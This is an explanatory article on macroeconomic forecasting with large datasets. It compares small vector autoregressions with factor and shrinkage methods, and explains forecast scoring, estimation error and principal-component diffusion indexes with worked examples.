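# Forecasting with large macroeconomic datasets: when factor, reduced-rank and index models beat small vector autoregressions

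## Which models are being compared, and how is a forecast scored?

Macroeconomic forecasting means predicting output, employment, inflation, interest rates and similar quantities, usually some months or years ahead. Central banks use these forecasts to set policy, and governments and firms use them to plan. For the United States, anyone can download more than a hundred monthly series, from housing permits to exchange rates, most of them going back to 1959, but the standard statistical models use only a handful at a time. In the late 1990s, econometricians began to build models that use the whole collection, either by condensing it into a few summary series or by limiting how far any one series can move the forecast. Whether these models forecast better than the small ones is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the comparison is set up.

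Take growth in US industrial production over the next twelve months, a target from Stock and Watson's *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002). They define growth over a horizon of $h$ months as

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = \frac{1200}{h}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{IP_{t+h}}{IP_t}\right),$$

where $IP_t$ is the index of industrial production in month $t$ and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The factor $1200/h$ puts growth over any horizon into percent per year. If the index goes from 100 to 103 in twelve months, the target is 2.96. The monthly counterpart, $y_t = 1200\ln(IP_t/IP_{t-1})$, is growth in the latest month at an annual rate, and the twelve-month target is simply the average of the next twelve of these.

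### The autoregression and the small VAR

An autoregression (AR) forecasts a series from its own past values only. With $p$ lags it reads

$$y_{t+1} = \alpha + \phi_1 y_t + \phi_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, each $\phi$ is the weight on one past month, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of next month's growth that the past does not predict. Ordinary least squares (OLS) estimates the constant and weights by minimising the sum of squared errors over the estimation sample. An AR(1) has one lag. Forecasters often choose the number of lags with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs fit against a penalty for each extra coefficient. Stock and Watson use it to select from zero to six lags at every forecast date.

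A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several variables together, regressing each of them on past values of all of them. The economist Christopher Sims brought it into macroeconomics, and Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, still call it the natural starting point for small systems. Their running example has three variables: output growth $g_t$, inflation $\pi_t$ and a short-term interest rate $r_t$. With four lags, the equation for output growth is

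$$g_t = c_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(a_i\,g_{t-i} + b_i\,\pi_{t-i} + d_i\,r_{t-i}\right) + u_{1,t}.$$

The constant is $c_1$, the error is $u_{1,t}$, and $a_i$, $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the weights on output growth, inflation and the interest rate $i$ months earlier. Inflation and the interest rate have equations of the same form with their own coefficients. Stacking the three variables in a vector $z_t$ gives the compact version,

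$$z_t = c + A_1 z_{t-1} + A_2 z_{t-2} + A_3 z_{t-3} + A_4 z_{t-4} + u_t,$$

in which $c$ holds the three constants, $u_t$ the three errors, and each $A_i$ is a three-by-three matrix of weights on the values $i$ months back.

The small VAR that Stock and Watson compared with their large-dataset forecasts has this form, except that inflation and the 90-day Treasury bill rate enter as monthly changes. They also tried choosing the number of lags by BIC, which often selected only one. That version forecast somewhat worse, so they reported the four-lag version as the fairer comparison.

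Each equation in a VAR with $n$ variables and $p$ lags has $np+1$ coefficients. For the small VAR that is $3\times 4+1 = 13$, few enough to estimate from a few hundred months of data. The largest system in Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin's *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions* (2010) has 131 variables and 13 lags, so each equation has $131\times 13+1 = 1{,}704$ coefficients and the whole system has 223,224. They estimated it on 120 months of data at a time. OLS has no unique solution when coefficients outnumber observations, so an unrestricted version of this model cannot produce a forecast.

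Waiting for more data would not help much, and using fewer lags helps less than one might hope. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) uses VARs with six lags. With all 120 series, each equation has 721 coefficients, while the first estimation sample has 300 months. Even when OLS has a unique solution, the estimation error from so many coefficients can outweigh the benefit of the extra series. Every large-dataset method restricts those coefficients in some way.

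### The data

Most of the American tests use some edition of the same dataset. McCracken and Ng (2015), in *FRED-MD*, trace it to 76 monthly series that James Stock and Mark Watson assembled in 1996. Stock and Watson wanted series that covered the main aggregates, the important leading indicators and a broad range of other variables, with definitions that stayed consistent over time. Their diffusion index study used 215 series in 14 categories, and 149 of those series covered the whole period from 1959 to 1998. An edition of 132 series followed in 2005. Researchers usually mean this edition when they refer to "the Stock-Watson dataset", and Bańbura and colleagues took their 131 variables from it.

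These panels came largely from commercial databases. The licence on the later ones forbade redistribution, which became a problem when journals began asking authors to post their data. McCracken and Ng built a free replacement, FRED-MD, with the data desk of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It started with 134 series, 19 of which needed repair, often because a source had changed its definitions. For example, the United States switched its industrial classification in 1992, so old manufacturing figures had to be joined to new ones. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers a new file every month and an archive of old ones back to August 1999. According to the documentation of the macroforecast software package, the April 2026 file has 126 series and 807 monthly observations, which is still fewer than half the months that 1,704 coefficients would require.

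The switch from commercial data to FRED-MD seems not to have spoiled comparisons between older and newer papers. When McCracken and Ng forecast output, employment and prices with the leading common factor from each dataset, the mean squared errors differed by about two percent at most.

Forecasters transform most of these series before putting them in a model, so that each is roughly stationary, meaning that its average and variability do not drift over time. Otherwise, a regression on trending series, such as industrial production, which has grown for most of its history, can show a relationship where none exists. Stock and Watson took logarithms of most series that were not already rates or percentages, then took the change from one month to the next. For prices, they differenced the logarithm twice, so their models use changes in inflation. Accordingly, the inflation target is average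 inflation over the next $h$ months minus inflation in the latest month.

They then standardised every series to mean zero and variance one so that a volatile series would not dominate a summary of the panel merely because of its units. They treated as missing any observation more than ten interquartile ranges from the median, typically the result of a coding error or a strike. Bańbura and colleagues instead kept their variables in levels to retain the information in the trends, and relied on shrinkage to handle persistence.

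### Imitating a forecaster at work

Researchers score a method on past data so that they don't have to wait decades for outcomes. Stock and Watson estimated every model on data from January 1959 to January 1970, then made a forecast. They added February 1970, re-estimated everything, including the standardisation and the choice of lags, and forecast again, continuing month by month until the outcomes ran out in December 1998. This is a pseudo out-of-sample test with an expanding window (many papers call it "recursive"). A rolling window has a fixed length, so the oldest month drops out whenever a new one is added. An expanding window gives more precise estimates if the economy's behaviour is stable, while a rolling window discards old data that may no longer reflect how the economy behaves. Bańbura and colleagues used a rolling window of the latest ten years and found that the choice of window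 made no qualitative difference.

The "pseudo" matters because statistical agencies publish a first figure quickly and correct it for months or years afterwards, so the data that researchers download today contain the corrections. *MACROCAST* (2026), by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, cites an average absolute revision to GDP growth of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A dataset as it stood on a particular date is called a vintage. Each new vintage adds recent figures and revises earlier months, so it is in effect a new panel. Stock and Watson used the May 1999 release throughout, so their simulated forecasts made as of 1970 used figures that nobody had at the time. A real-time test avoids this by using, at each date, only the vintage available then.

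Using revised data benefits all the models in a test, so it should affect the ratio of their errors less than the errors themselves. The effect may not cancel out entirely, however, because a model that relies on heavily revised series benefits more from the final figures.

Publication delays also differ across series. In FRED-MD, the stock market price-earnings ratio arrives about six months late, and the Michigan survey of consumer sentiment about a year late. In the April 2015 vintage, twelve series had gaps at the end of the sample and nine had gaps at the start. This problem is rare with a three-variable VAR, but a forecaster using a hundred series faces it every month and must either drop the late series or fill in the missing values.

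### Reaching twelve months ahead

An equation for next month does not by itself give a forecast for the next twelve. One solution is to iterate: predict next month, feed the prediction back in as though it were data, predict the month after, and carry on. With an AR(1), the forecast two months ahead is $\alpha + \phi(\alpha + \phi y_t)$. Averaging the twelve monthly predictions gives the forecast of growth over the year. The alternative is a direct forecast, from a separate regression for each horizon with the long-horizon target on the left:

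$$y^{12}_{t+12} = \beta + \rho_1 y_t + \dots + \rho_p y_{t-p+1} + e_{t+12}.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ and $\rho$ play the same role as $\alpha$ and $\phi$, but OLS fits them to twelve-month growth, and $e_{t+12}$ is the error at that horizon.

Iterating uses the data more efficiently if the one-month model is correct. If the model is wrong, for example because it has too few lags, iterating compounds the error, whereas the direct regression at least fits the horizon of interest. Much of the theoretical literature tended to favour direct forecasts on the grounds that simple models are surely wrong. But when Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004) tested both methods on 171 US monthly series in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, iterated forecasts usually had smaller errors, and their advantage grew with the horizon.

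Prices, wages and money were the exception. With four lags, direct forecasts of these series a year ahead had a mean squared error 13 percent lower on average than iterated forecasts. The difference vanished with twelve lags, which suggests that it came from the short lag length rather than from iterating. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a compatible conclusion in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Their theory and simulations show that iterated forecasts are more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most.

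Comparisons of large and small models often mix iterated and direct forecasts. Stock and Watson iterated their VAR but computed the AR and factor forecasts directly. Carriero and colleagues, in the language-model study, computed the factor forecast directly and iterated the Bayesian VAR. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from this difference in method rather than from the number of series. For industrial production, any bias probably helped Stock and Watson's VAR, since iterating tends to suit measures of real activity.

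### Errors, ratios and benchmarks

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Squaring the errors and averaging them over all forecast dates gives the mean squared error (MSE), in which a few large misses, typically around recessions, can count for more than years of small ones. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root and has the units of the target. Most papers report neither on its own but divide by the error of a benchmark:

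$$\text{relative MSE} = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{benchmark}}}, \qquad \text{relative RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{relative MSE}}.$$

A ratio below one means the model forecast better than the benchmark over the evaluation period, but a statistical test is needed to judge whether the gain is more than luck.

Relative MSE and relative RMSE can make the same forecasts look very different. In Stock and Watson's test, the AR had an RMSE of about 4.9 percentage points for twelve-month growth in industrial production. One of their factor forecasts had a relative MSE of 0.57, which means a relative RMSE of about 0.75 and an RMSE of about 3.7 points. Its MSE was therefore 43 percent lower than the AR's, and its RMSE about 25 percent lower. Taking the square root of a relative MSE gives the relative RMSE for a single series and, approximately, for a median across series, but not for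 an average. For example, relative RMSEs of 0.6 and 1.0 average 0.8, which squares to 0.64, but the corresponding relative MSEs average 0.68.

Papers can use the same label for different ratios. Bańbura and colleagues report a ratio of MSEs as "RMSFE", where the R evidently stands for "relative". In the language-model study by Carriero and colleagues, "RMSFE" is the square root of such a ratio, so a value of 0.80 in the first paper corresponds to 0.89 in the second.

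Benchmarks differ as well.

| Study | Benchmark | Published ratio | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Watson | AR, up to six lags chosen by BIC | MSE | Revised, May 1999 release |
| Bańbura and colleagues | Random walk with drift | MSE, labelled "RMSFE" | Revised, to 2003 |
| McCracken and Ng | AR, lags chosen by BIC | MSE | Revised, to 2014 |
| Carriero and colleagues, language-model study | AR(1) | RMSE, labelled "RMSFE" | Revised, to 2022 |
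| Carriero and colleagues, *MACROCAST* | AR(1) | RMSE | Real-time vintages |
| Chen and Wang | Latest observed value | RMSE | Revised, to 2024 |

A random walk with drift, applied to the logarithm of employment, predicts that employment will grow at its average pace whether the last few months were a boom or a slump. An AR in growth rates uses recent growth to forecast, so it is usually harder to beat when growth is persistent. A model with a relative MSE of 0.8 against the random walk may therefore be no more accurate than the AR.

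The forecast target can also differ between papers. Chen and Wang forecast growth in the single month $h$ months ahead, not cumulative growth over the interval. Single-month growth at an annual rate is very volatile, and their test period includes 2020, so even the one-month-ahead RMSEs for industrial production are 27 percentage points or more. Comparing these with Stock and Watson's 4.9 would not help in judging the models.

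Dividing one relative MSE by another from the same test changes the benchmark, because the common denominator cancels. For twelve-month industrial production, Stock and Watson's factor forecast had an MSE of 0.57 relative to the AR, and their small VAR had an MSE of 0.97 relative to the AR. The factor forecast's MSE relative to the small VAR is therefore 0.57/0.97, or 0.59.

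## Why can adding informative series make a forecast worse?

Forecasters have to estimate the weight on each series from past data, and every estimate is a little wrong. With a hundred series, these errors can harm the forecast more than the series improve it, even when each series contains real information about the target. If forecasters knew the best weights, adding a series could never hurt, because a useless one would get a weight of zero. In a simple case, the loss of accuracy from estimating the weights can be calculated exactly.

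### Three parts of the error

Let $y$ be next month's target and $x$ a list of $K$ predictors known today, all with mean zero. Write $m$ for the forecast of someone who knew everything relevant to $y$, and $x'\beta$ for the best weighted sum of the $K$ predictors. The forecaster uses $x'\hat\beta$, where $\hat\beta$ holds the least-squares weights from $T$ past months. The forecast error then has three parts:

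$$y - x'\hat\beta = (y-m) + (m - x'\beta) + x'(\beta-\hat\beta).$$

Squaring this and averaging gives three squares and some cross products, and the cross products average to zero. Nothing known today correlates with the surprise $y-m$. The omitted part $m-x'\beta$ does not correlate with the predictors, since otherwise a different set of weights would forecast better. And $\hat\beta$ comes from other months and is right on average. What remains is

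$$E(y-x'\hat\beta)^2 = \sigma^2 + B + E\big[(x'(\hat\beta-\beta))^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is noise that no forecaster can avoid, $B$ is the error from what the predictors leave out, and the last term is sampling error in the coefficients. Statisticians usually describe the choice between the last two terms as a trade-off between bias and variance. *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (2011), for example, divides a method's avoidable error into "variance" and "prediction bias". More observations reduce the variance but not this bias, while adding predictors usually reduces the bias and increases the variance.

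The sampling term has an exact value when the months are independent and the variables jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. Let $s^2=\sigma^2+B$ be the error variance with known coefficients. For a given $T\times K$ table $X$ of past predictors, the least-squares weights have covariance matrix $s^2(X'X)^{-1}$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the predictors, the expected sampling error in the forecast is therefore $s^2$ times the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\Sigma(X'X)^{-1}$. For Gaussian predictors the average of $(X'X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(T-K-1)$, so $\Sigma$ cancels and leaves the trace of a $K\times K$ identity matrix, which is $K$. The total is

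$$E(y-x'\hat\beta)^2 = s^2\left(1+\frac{K}{T-K-1}\right),$$

provided $T$ is greater than $K+1$. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give this proof in a paper about machine-learning classifiers, and describe the result as classical.

If the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance one, each weight has a sampling variance of about $s^2/T$, so $K$ weights together produce a sampling error of roughly $Ks^2/T$. The exact formula has a smaller denominator because least squares must also estimate how the predictors move together, which it does badly when $K$ is close to $T$. With 100 predictors and 200 months, the rough formula gives a sampling error of $0.5s^2$ and the exact one gives $1.01s^2$. Omitted information adds $B$ to the error directly and also makes the weights on the included predictors noisier, since $B$ is part of $s^2$.

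Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample inference and forecasting in misspecified factor models*, take a large-sample version of this result from a handbook chapter, *Forecasting with Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2006). In that version, the variance of the forecast is proportional to the number of series divided by the number of periods, so it grows as series are added, even if all of them are relevant. Carrasco and Rossi add that macroeconomic predictors tend to be highly correlated, which makes it hard to invert the matrix $X'X$ precisely. This is a problem for interpreting the coefficients, but less obviously one for forecasting, because $\Sigma$ has dropped out of the formula. Least squares may put a large positive weight on one measure of employment and a large negative weight on another, but the two errors offset each other as long as the series keep moving together.

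### A hundred series with one thing in common

Suppose the target is $y = f + \text{noise}$, where $f$ is an unobserved common factor. The forecaster has 100 series, $x_i = f + e_i$, where $e_i$ is a disturbance specific to series $i$. The factor, the noise and the disturbances are independent with variance one, and there are 200 months of data. Each series therefore has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so every one is informative.

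With no predictors, the forecast is zero, so the expected squared error is the variance of $y$, which is 2. With $K$ series, the part of $f$ that remains unknown has variance $1/(K+1)$, so $s^2 = 1 + 1/(K+1)$. Substituting this $s^2$ into the formula gives the expected squared error with $K$ series.

| Predictors | Noise | Left out | Sampling error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
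| None | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One series | 1 | 0.500 | 0.008 | 1.51 |
| Three series | 1 | 0.250 | 0.019 | 1.27 |
| Twelve series | 1 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 1.15 |
| All 100 series | 1 | 0.010 | 1.020 | 2.03 |
| The average of all 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 1.015 |

The first few series improve the forecast a lot, but the regression on all 100 has a larger expected error than a forecast that ignores the data, even though together the series determine $f$ almost exactly. Their average contains the same information about $f$ but needs only one coefficient, so a forecast based on it has half the error of the full regression.

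A forecaster who looked only at the in-sample fit would not notice the problem. Least squares fits the weights to the noise in the 200 months as well as the signal, leaving an average squared residual of about 0.5 with all 100 series. The $R^2$, or share of the target's variance explained by the regression, is therefore about 0.75. With the true weights it would be 0.50, and with the estimated weights it is slightly below zero in new data. *Designing for Prediction* (2026), which develops similar formulas for planning studies, accordingly calls the in-sample $R^2$ a biased estimator.

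Real data show the same pattern. In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, Stock and Watson (2004) used 131 monthly US series to forecast nine of them up to twelve months ahead, between 1974 and 2003. Their benchmark was an average of many small forecasts, each based on the target's own past and one other series. Least squares on all the predictors often had two or even three times the benchmark's MSE. The plain AR, which uses no other series, had an MSE only 10 percent above the benchmark on average. In tests by Bańbura and colleagues, a seven-variable VAR with 13 lags, estimated by least squares, had an MSE between 4.5 and 47 times that of a random walk.

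Least squares does roughly as badly as the formula implies. With 131 series and four lags of the target, the expected squared error is about 4.5 times $s^2$ for the roughly 175 months available in 1974, and 1.35 times $s^2$ by the end of 2003. Stock and Watson also found that the least-squares forecasts varied more than the series they were predicting. A good forecast should vary less than its target, because it leaves out the unpredictable part. In the 100-series example, the ideal forecast has a variance of 0.99 and the least-squares forecast 2.01, more than half of which is sampling error.

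### When does one more series pay?

Suppose the forecaster is considering one more predictor, which would bring the number to $K$. Let $b$ be its coefficient in the larger regression, and $v$ its independent variance, that is, the variance of the part of it that the other predictors cannot explain. Leaving it out adds $b^2v$ to the error variance but saves one coefficient. Comparing the formula with and without the new predictor shows that including it pays only if

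$$(T-K-1)\,b^2 v > s^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the noise variance with the predictor included. When $K$ is small relative to $T$, this is close to the simpler rule $T b^2 v > s^2$. Sudjianto and Burakov prove a more general version, for replacing any number of predictors with a smaller number of combinations.

The simpler rule is to include a series if its true coefficient is larger than its standard error. The usual test of statistical significance requires an estimate about twice its standard error, so a series can improve a forecast without being significant. The forecaster sees only the estimated ratio, the t-statistic. Sampling error raises its square by about one on average, so a true squared ratio of one corresponds to a squared t-statistic of about two. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is more lenient than the BIC, has the same threshold in large samples. Stock and Watson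 note that with uncorrelated predictors, it keeps those with t-statistics above $\sqrt{2}$.

In the example, the first series passes the test easily. Its coefficient is 1/2 and its variance is 2, so $Tb^2v$ is 100, against a noise variance of 1.5. The hundredth series has a coefficient of 1/101 and an independent variance of 1.01, so $Tb^2v$ is only 0.02, against a noise variance of 1.01. The expected error is lowest with twelve series and rises as more are added. The best number of series grows slowly with the sample. With 800 months, roughly the length of today's FRED-MD, it would be 26. *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983) likewise concludes that the best number of regressors is a small fraction of the number of data points. *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression* (Breiman, 1992) says that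 when there are many predictors, a least-squares fit to all of them is "rarely wise".

The other 88 series can still improve the forecast if the forecaster averages them. Adding their average to the twelve series as a thirteenth predictor lowers the expected squared error from 1.15 to 1.08, so the average passes the test even though each series fails it alone. A single series adds too little information to offset the error from estimating its coefficient. Together the 88 series add much more information, and if the forecaster fixes their relative weights in advance, they still require only one coefficient.

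Averaging all 100 series largely cancels the disturbances $e_i$, leaving $f$ plus an error with variance 1/100. Equal weights are exactly right here because the example makes all the series equally informative. With real data, a forecaster has to find suitable weights, most often by principal components, which chooses them based on how the series move together. Stock and Watson prove in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* that when a few factors do drive the series, forecasts from these estimated indexes approach those made with the true factors as the numbers of series and months both grow.

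Besides averaging, forecasters can use weak predictors by shrinking their coefficients. Knox, Stock and Watson (2000), in *Empirical Bayes Forecasts of One Time Series Using Many Predictors*, consider the case in which each predictor makes a small but nonzero contribution. They start from the well-known result that least squares is inadmissible with three or more predictors, which means that some other estimator has an expected error at least as low for all values of the true coefficients and lower for some. Their alternative keeps all the predictors and estimates from the data how far to shrink the coefficients.

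### The same hundred series, a different target

Now suppose the series stay the same but the target becomes $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$. Housing starts might be an example, since building permits are a natural predictor and most other series matter only through the general state of the economy. The target's variance is now 3. A regression on $x_1$ alone omits no relevant predictor and has an expected squared error of about 1.005.

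The average does far worse, with an error of about 2.00. It still tracks $f$, but $e_1$, the disturbance specific to the first series, now also helps to predict the target. The average contains only a hundredth of $e_1$, so it misses 0.99 of predictable variance. Least squares on all 100 series omits nothing, but it has to estimate 99 coefficients whose true value is zero, so its expected error is nearly the same, at 2.01.

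By Sudjianto and Burakov's threshold, the average has a lower error than least squares on all the series only when the sample is shorter than 201 months. With 800 months, least squares would have an expected squared error of 1.14, while the average would remain at 1.99.

The two cases show that compressing the data into an average wins when the predictive signal is common to many series and loses when it is specific to one. A forecaster cannot tell which case applies by counting the series or measuring how closely they move together, because the hundred series are identical in both cases and only their relation to the target differs. Carrasco and Rossi simulate a similar case, in which a few factors summarise the predictors well but do not help to forecast the target. Standard factor forecasts did worse there than the other methods they tested, including one that takes the target into account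 when it combines the predictors.

A forecaster who suspects that a particular series matters can use it alongside the average. Using both $x_1$ and the average gives an expected squared error of 1.02 when the signal is common and 1.01 when it is specific to $x_1$. In either case, this is about 0.005 higher than the error from using only the better of the two predictors. Similarly, factor forecasts usually keep the target's own lags in the regression.

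This requires knowing which series to keep. That is easy in the example, because $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.82 with the target and the others have 0.41, a difference that 200 months of data would almost certainly reveal. It is much harder when the signals are weaker. Among 100 irrelevant series, about five will look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. A forecaster can't try every combination of series either. Stock and Watson calculate that doing so with 130 predictors would take about $4\times10^{28}$ years at a thousand regressions per second.

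### Where monthly data break the assumptions

The formula assumes that each month is an independent draw and that the predictors are unrelated to the errors of any month, past or future. Macroeconomic series violate these assumptions. In an autoregression, for example, this month's error becomes part of next month's predictor. Least squares is then biased in a finite sample, so the cross products vanish only approximately. With a few lags and several hundred months, this is probably a minor problem.

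Direct forecasts at long horizons raise a more serious problem. Growth over the twelve months from January and growth over the twelve months from February have eleven months in common, so their forecast errors are strongly correlated. Two hundred such observations contain only seventeen years that do not overlap. The overlap has almost no effect on the precision of a predictor's coefficient if the predictor is uncorrelated from month to month. But if its monthly autocorrelation is 0.9 and the monthly shocks are independent, the sampling variance of its coefficient is about eight times as large as the usual formula implies, and 200 months provide only as much information as about 24 independent observations. Stock and Watson found little sign of this problem in their data. One of their methods gave essentially identical forecasts whether or not they corrected its t-statistics for the overlap,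 apparently because most of their principal components had little autocorrelation. Interest rate levels and spreads are much more persistent, so a forecaster who uses them should not assume that the overlap will be harmless.

The formula also assumes that the true coefficients never change. If they do, a rolling window can help, but its smaller $T$ increases sampling error. Stock and Watson tried a rolling window of 120 months, which was too short to fit all 131 predictors by least squares, so they drew 60 at random. Even with 60, the formula gives an expected squared error of twice $s^2$. The expanding window had the lower MSE on average for every method, so in their data discarding observations seems to have hurt forecasts more than adapting to change helped.

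Finally, economic series have more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict, most obviously in the spring of 2020. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that with many predictors the Gaussian case is close to the most favourable one for a linear forecast. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the formula understated the error when the predictors had heavy tails and the sample was small. For a large regression on a few hundred months of real data, $K/(T-K-1)$ is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of the added forecast error.

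## How do factor models turn a hundred series into a few predictors?

Unlike the equal weights that suited the hundred-series example, a factor model allows for several common forces and for differences in how series respond to them. Real series respond by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions, as output and unemployment do.

### The model

Let $X_t$ be the list of $N$ standardised series in month $t$. The approximate factor model splits it into two parts:

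$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t.$$

$F_t$ contains the values in month $t$ of $r$ factors, which are unobserved series that each move many observed ones. $\Lambda$ is an $N\times r$ matrix of loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The idiosyncratic component, $e_t$, is what the factors don't explain. With two factors, series $i$ is $x_{it}=\lambda_{i1}F_{1t}+\lambda_{i2}F_{2t}+e_{it}$.

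Classical factor analysis assumes that the idiosyncratic components are unrelated to one another and to their own past. Stock and Watson consider this unrealistic for macroeconomic data. Alternative measures of the money supply, for example, may still move together after accounting for the common factors. The approximate factor model allows such correlation as long as it is weak or confined to small groups of series.

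Another equation connects the panel to the target:

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta'F_t + \gamma'w_t + \varepsilon_{t+h},$$

where $w_t$ usually contains the target's own recent values. The panel enters only through $F_t$, so with 215 series and three factors, the forecaster estimates three coefficients for the whole panel. The price is an assumption that the idiosyncratic components of the other series do not help to forecast the target.

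Some series respond to a common force with a delay. Suppose a single force $f_t$ moves new orders at once and employment a month later. Orders then depend on $f_t$ and employment on $f_{t-1}$. Because the model has no lags, it counts $f_t$ and $f_{t-1}$ as two factors, so that orders load on one and employment on the other. In general, $q$ forces that act with up to $s$ lags become $r=q(s+1)$ factors. Econometricians call the original forces dynamic factors and the longer list static factors. The conversion needs a finite number of lags, so it can only approximate a force whose effects fade gradually but never end.

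### From the panel to a forecast

Stock and Watson introduced the diffusion index forecast in a working paper, *Diffusion Indexes* (1998), from which both of their 2002 articles grew. They took the name from the indexes that business-cycle analysts had long used to measure common movement in the economy. To forecast twelve-month growth in industrial production from January 1970, Stock and Watson proceed as follows:

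1. Transform each series to make it stationary, standardise it, and treat extreme outliers as missing.
2. Compute the principal components of the panel up to January 1970, and take the first few as estimates of the factors.
3. Regress twelve-month growth on the factors, and usually the monthly growth rates, known at the start of each twelve-month period. The last usable starting month is January 1969, because growth over the following year ends in January 1970.
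4. Put the January 1970 values of the factors and growth rates into the fitted equation.

Principal components are the factors and loadings that fit the panel best, in the sense of minimising

$$\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_{it}-\lambda_i'F_t\right)^2.$$

This resembles a regression in which both the coefficients and the regressors are unknown, yet it has an exact solution. Put the panel in a $T\times N$ table $X$. The estimated loadings are the eigenvectors of $X'X$ with the $r$ largest eigenvalues, scaled so that the squared loadings on each factor average one. An eigenvector here is a set of weights on the series, and its eigenvalue measures how much the weighted sum varies. The estimated factors are then

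$$\hat F_t = \hat\Lambda' X_t / N,$$

so each is a weighted average of the month's data. In the hundred-series example, the true covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 101 and ninety-nine eigenvalues of 1. The eigenvector for the largest gives every series the same weight, so apart from sampling error, principal components lead back to the simple average.

The factors are not unique. Replacing two of them with their sum and difference, and adjusting the loadings, fits the panel equally well. The forecast does not change, because the regression coefficients adjust too, but naming the factors becomes risky. Stock and Watson nevertheless looked at which series each factor explained. The first mainly tracked output and employment, and the second interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. The next four tracked interest rates, stock returns, inflation and housing starts, respectively.

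The BIC usually determined the number of factors and lags. Even the largest equation allowed had only 19 coefficients, compared with 13 in each equation of the small VAR.

### Filling the gaps

Principal components require a complete table, but 66 of Stock and Watson's 215 series had gaps, started late or ended early. To fill in the missing values, Stock and Watson used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts with factors estimated from the 149 complete series. In a model with one factor, if a series has a loading of 0.8 and the factor is 1.5 in a month with no observation, the algorithm fills in 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. It then recomputes the principal components from the completed table, updates the loadings and the filled-in values, and repeats until the estimates settle.

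The same method can combine monthly and quarterly data. Suppose a series is published only as a quarterly average, which is 0.8 for a given quarter, and the factors imply monthly values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Those values average 0.5, so the algorithm adds 0.3 to each, giving 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which average 0.8.

A forecaster can therefore keep series that arrive late. However, the estimate for a wholly missing month comes from the factors alone, so it adds no new information about them, and the forecast misses any surprise in the late data.

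### Why the noise averages out

Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows the loadings. Regressing the month's $N$ observations on them gives an estimate $\tilde F_t$ of the factors, with error

$$\tilde F_t - F_t = \left(\frac{\Lambda'\Lambda}{N}\right)^{-1}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i e_{it}.$$

This error vanishes as the panel grows only if the average of the idiosyncratic terms shrinks to zero and $\Lambda'\Lambda/N$ does not. The second condition requires the factors to be pervasive, meaning that each accounts for a share of the panel's variance that does not shrink to zero as more series are added.

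The correlation between the idiosyncratic components determines whether their average shrinks towards zero as series are added. If 100 components have variance one and are independent, their average has a variance of 0.01. If they fall into groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance is 0.03, and it still shrinks towards zero as more groups are added. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.109, and with a thousand series it is still 0.101. A small correlation across the whole panel is more harmful than a large one within small groups because it amounts to another factor that the model has left out.

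In practice the forecaster must also estimate the loadings, which requires many months as well as many series. With both, principal components still recover the factors, up to their signs. Stock and Watson use this to prove that the forecast approaches the infeasible optimal forecast, which uses the true factors and coefficients. The proof doesn't restrict how fast $N$ grows relative to $T$, so the panel can have more series than months. It assumes that the factors are pervasive and stationary, that the idiosyncratic components are weakly correlated, and that OLS could estimate the forecasting equation consistently if the factors were observable. The loadings can drift over time if the changes are small and mostly unrelated across series, but the proof doesn't cover a simultaneous shift in the loadings of a large part of the panel.

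Stock and Watson simulated panels of realistic size to test how well this works, comparing forecasts from the estimated factors with forecasts from the true ones. To score the match, they divided the mean squared gap between the two forecasts by the mean square of the true-factor forecast, then subtracted the result from one. A score of one means the forecasts are identical. All the simulations below have five factors, and the forecaster knows this number.

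| Simulated panel | Months | Series | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 100 | 100 | 0.93 |
| Independent noise | 100 | 500 | 0.98 |
| Independent noise, small sample | 25 | 50 | 0.65 |
| About a quarter of the series irrelevant | 100 | 333 | 0.96 |
| Idiosyncratic autocorrelation of 0.9 | 100 | 250 | 0.84 |
| Correlated noise, persistent factors, drifting loadings and irrelevant series | 100 | 250 | 0.71 |

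These scores look better than they are. The target in the simulations is the sum of the five factors plus noise with variance one, so the factors have a combined variance of about 5. A score of 0.93 therefore means a mean squared gap of about 0.35, which raises the mean squared forecast error by about a third. Factors usually explain much less of a real macroeconomic target, so errors in estimating them should matter less relative to the noise.

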